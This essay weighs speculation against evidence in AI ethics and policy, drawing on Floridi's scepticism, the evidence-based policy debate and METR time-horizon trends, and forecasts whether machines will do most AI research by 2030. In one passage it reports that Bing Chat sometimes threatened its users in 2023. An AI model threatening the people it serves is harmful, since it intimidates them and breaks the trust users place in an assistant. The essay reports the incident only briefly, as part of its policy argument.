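In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, science would have to go ahead without ethical guidance, and ethicists would have to give up some of their most important projects. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and thought people should concentrate on whatever was most valuable. A severe enough disaster may be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely.

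Suppose a disaster has a probability *p*, and preparing for it costs *c* and would avoid a loss of *s*. On average, preparation is worthwhile when:

*p* × *s* > *c*

If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £10 billion, preventing the loss saves an expected £10 million, so it makes sense to spend £1 million on prevention. If the chance is one in a million, the expected saving is only £10,000, and most of the £1 million would be wasted. This calculation is little help when nobody can say which probability is nearer the truth.

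Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that time spent on remote possibilities is taken away from existing problems. While ethicists discussed machines that could read minds, they mostly overlooked electrical stimulation deep in the brain. Doctors were already using it to treat Parkinson's disease, and it can alter patients' moods and even personalities. This is a good objection to what ethicists were doing, but it doesn't refute Roache's principle. If spending £1 million on an existing problem would save £50 million, her principle would favour that problem too.

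In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson distinguishes between two uses of far-fetched cases. A philosopher may use one to test a moral principle that is supposed to hold in all circumstances, though she needs a reason to think it should hold in circumstances that extreme. Far-fetched cases are harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can draw attention away from more urgent problems. A story about a machine that runs the world may therefore be a good test of a theory of freedom without giving lawmakers a reason to pass a law.

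### Logically possible, utterly implausible

In 2015, Floridi made a similar complaint about AI in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. By "true AI" he meant machines with minds, like the robots in films. He mocked both the *singularitarians*, who expect an artificial superintelligence in the foreseeable future and fear that it will dominate humanity, and the *AItheists*, who think they can prove that true AI will never exist. Floridi himself holds that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible".

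Floridi thinks singularitarians rely on the ambiguity of "could". A person who already feels unwell has good reason to say "I could be sick tomorrow". It is also logically possible that a relative she has never heard of has just died and left her $10 million, but she would be foolish to spend the money. Floridi says superintelligence is possible only in this second sense. He argues that it adds nothing to say we would be in trouble if superintelligence appeared, because we would also be in trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

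He makes fun of extrapolation with a joke borrowed from *The Economist*. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and more than 30 pounds some 85 years later. At that rate, turkeys will be as heavy as people in 150 years and heavier than the Earth in 6,000. The arithmetic is correct, but everyone knows enough about turkeys to see that they will stop growing. Much less is known about what limits AI, so the joke is a fair warning against assuming that a trend will continue, but not evidence about where progress in AI will level off.

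Floridi's main reason for calling true AI implausible was that nobody knew how to begin engineering it, partly because scientists understood so little about the brain. In 2015, that was a good reason not to promise true AI by 2025. But, as in Friedman's reply to Calo, the same ignorance is a weak reason to rule it out, or to call all concern about it "laughable", as Floridi did.

Floridi's claim is also narrower than it looks. He expected machines to do more and more tasks better than people while being no cleverer than a toaster. His view of true AI could still be right even if a machine without a mind did most scientific research and put many scientists out of work.

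His phrase "utterly implausible" specified no test or date, but he did make one prediction that people could check. He promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. No program won it by then.

In a later essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he compared the future of AI to a dark room where someone can panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. The advice is sensible if the light is already there to turn on. With AI, people first have to produce the evidence by testing systems and publishing the results, and they disagree about who should have to do that.

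### Whether governments should wait

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. In the same year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". They argued that a policy that commits a government heavily should require a high standard of evidence for the risk.

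It is reasonable to ask for less evidence when a measure is cheap and easy to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable, but objects to using the lack of it as a reason to delay rules that would produce more. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Outsiders therefore lacked evidence that Microsoft had, and waiting would not have given it to them.

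Casper and colleagues also warn that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Under Laplace's rule of succession, nine successes would still leave a 1-in-11 chance of failure on the next flight. The rule is crude, and the engineers knew much more than the number of flights, but nine successes alone could not have shown that the shuttle was safe enough.

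Casper and colleagues' other main argument is historical. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and a physicist who wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Both sound much like some recent statements about AI. They add that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

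These precedents show that industries have used uncertainty to delay regulation. They don't show how often delay is a mistake, because the list leaves out false alarms. In 1976, after an American soldier died of swine flu, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine appears to have caused several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an illness that can paralyse people. The officials acted on incomplete evidence to prevent a catastrophe, as critics of the tobacco and oil industries wish others had done.

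Both sides have used climate change as an example. Nordmann praised the public response to it because people made sure the trend was real before they looked for ways to slow it. Casper and colleagues cite the same history as a warning against waiting too long to be sure.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

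Governments can reduce the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen aims for such rules. Bommasani and others who want evidence-based policy have since called for companies to test models before release, more public information about safety, better monitoring of harm, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. The two sides now disagree much less about these steps than about stricter ones, such as limits on what companies may build. Testing and reporting cost money, which small companies may find hard to afford, but a government can repeal such rules fairly easily if the risks turn out to be small.

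Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical about forecasts of risk. Casper and colleagues quote a book in which the two wrote that estimating the probability of a risk from AGI is not meaningful, because nobody has past data to check the estimates against. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. They recommend policies that make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

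Resilience is a good answer to uncertainty, since a hospital with secure computers is better off whether or not its attackers use AI. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on resilience. One that spends nothing on a danger is treating it as too unlikely or too mild to matter, even if it refuses to state a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will take decades to spread is also a long-range forecast. They have good historical reasons for it, but those reasons are based on technologies that could not do any of the work of installing themselves.

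### "Machines will do most AI research by 2030"

People on both sides could avoid some of these arguments by distinguishing between measurements, extrapolations and conjectures. The claim that machines will do most AI research by 2030, for example, mixes all three.

The prediction that AI will do most AI research first needs a clearer meaning. Suppose it means that before 1 January 2030, AI systems will do more than half of the research at the companies that build the leading models, counted by the hours that skilled people would have needed to do it. The weakness of this measure is that a machine could run thousands of dull experiments that no person would have bothered with, and so account for a large share of the hours while contributing few of the ideas.

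The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in programming and similar computer work, and then gives the same tasks to a model. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. If *h* is the horizon, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly:

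1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The number β describes how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer.

METR's figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

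The 16-hour figure is also close to the limit of what METR can measure. In May 2026 METR said that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it described the results it published in June as not robust. It can't say how far above 16 hours the best models are, so the words "at least" matter. A correction METR made in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, matters very little to a long forecast, because at one doubling every four months it delays any given horizon by less than six weeks.

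Any figure for 2029 based on METR's trend is an extrapolation, and it depends heavily on the period used to calculate the rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for all models since 2019. In June, Anthropic put it at roughly four months. The table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of March 2026 and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

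| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2029 | Time horizon at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7 | About 1 working year |
| 4 months | 11 | About 19 working years |
| 89 days | 15 | About 350 working years |

All three horizons are long enough for a great deal of research, so the claim may not depend on which rate is right. But it does depend on the doubling continuing for almost four more years, which no measurement made in 2026 can establish. A horizon of 350 working years is also hard to interpret, because METR cannot time a person on a task that long. And if a model succeeds at year-long projects only half the time, someone or something has to identify the failures.

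Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in its own research more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. If the share rose by as much again in the next six months, it would pass one half in early 2027, but this extrapolates from two points. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings. Floridi's warning not to ask people with a financial interest whether something is possible applies here, though nobody outside the company has the data to make a better estimate.

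Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. This may look like a contradiction, but the two findings fit together. If machines take over a share *s* of the work, and people spend the time they save on the rest, research speeds up by a factor of at most:

1 / (1 − *s*)

If machines do 26 per cent of the work, research moves 1.35 times as fast. They would have to do half the work to double the pace, and more than half once the time people spend supervising them is counted. The finding is good evidence against the claim that research at Anthropic has already escaped human control, but weak evidence about 2029.

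The rest of the claim is conjecture. One conjecture is that models that do well on tasks with a clear right answer will also learn to choose good questions and judge whether a result is interesting. Some independent evidence supports this, since the same models have improved at many things without a separate design for each. The evidence against it includes the two research projects in which the original scientists rejected the agents' results. Another conjecture is that research won't run short of something else, such as the computing power needed for experiments. The claim also assumes that companies and governments will allow machines to do this work, which no test of a model can settle.

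A forecaster should not assert that machines *will* do most AI research by 2030. She can say that they may, give a probability, and state which of the conjectures behind the claim she is least sure of. Researchers can investigate the claim by testing machines on longer tasks and asking independent scientists to judge the results. A government could also take a modest step, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by machines. That would be worth its small cost even if the claim had only a one-in-ten chance of being true.

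### "Machines will never do it"

Separating evidence from speculation in the same way weakens the opposite claim, that future artificial intelligence is impossible, even more. Sceptics can also cite measurements, including the rejected projects and the many long tasks on which agents still need human help, but these cover only the systems of 2026.

He also has very little to extrapolate from. The measured task length and share of research have both risen, so he can't conclude "never" by continuing those trends. They might level off, as many trends do, but he can't tell from METR's figures where that would happen.

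The remaining conjecture is that something permanent prevents machines from doing research. By Achinstein's stricter definition, the failures of today's agents are evidence for this only if a permanent obstacle probably explains them. A sceptic could argue that one does, but nobody has shown it yet. The claim that machines will never do research therefore remains a speculation in Achinstein's sense, and a bolder one than the claim about 2030.

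The claim that future artificial intelligence is impossible can still be useful as speculation. A researcher who suspects that machines can't judge which questions matter could design a test of that ability and repeat it with each new generation of models. If the models all failed in the same way while improving at everything else, her suspicion would have much better support than it has now.

Acting on "never" is riskier. A university that accepted this answer would keep training people for research jobs without planning for what they would do if machines took over the work. This would save the university the cost of planning if it were right, but its graduates would suffer if it were wrong.

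Someone who merely doubts the claim about 2030 doesn't have to defend any of this. As of October 2026, she can correctly say that nobody has shown that machines will do most AI research by then. She breaks the rule about assertion only if she adds that they won't.
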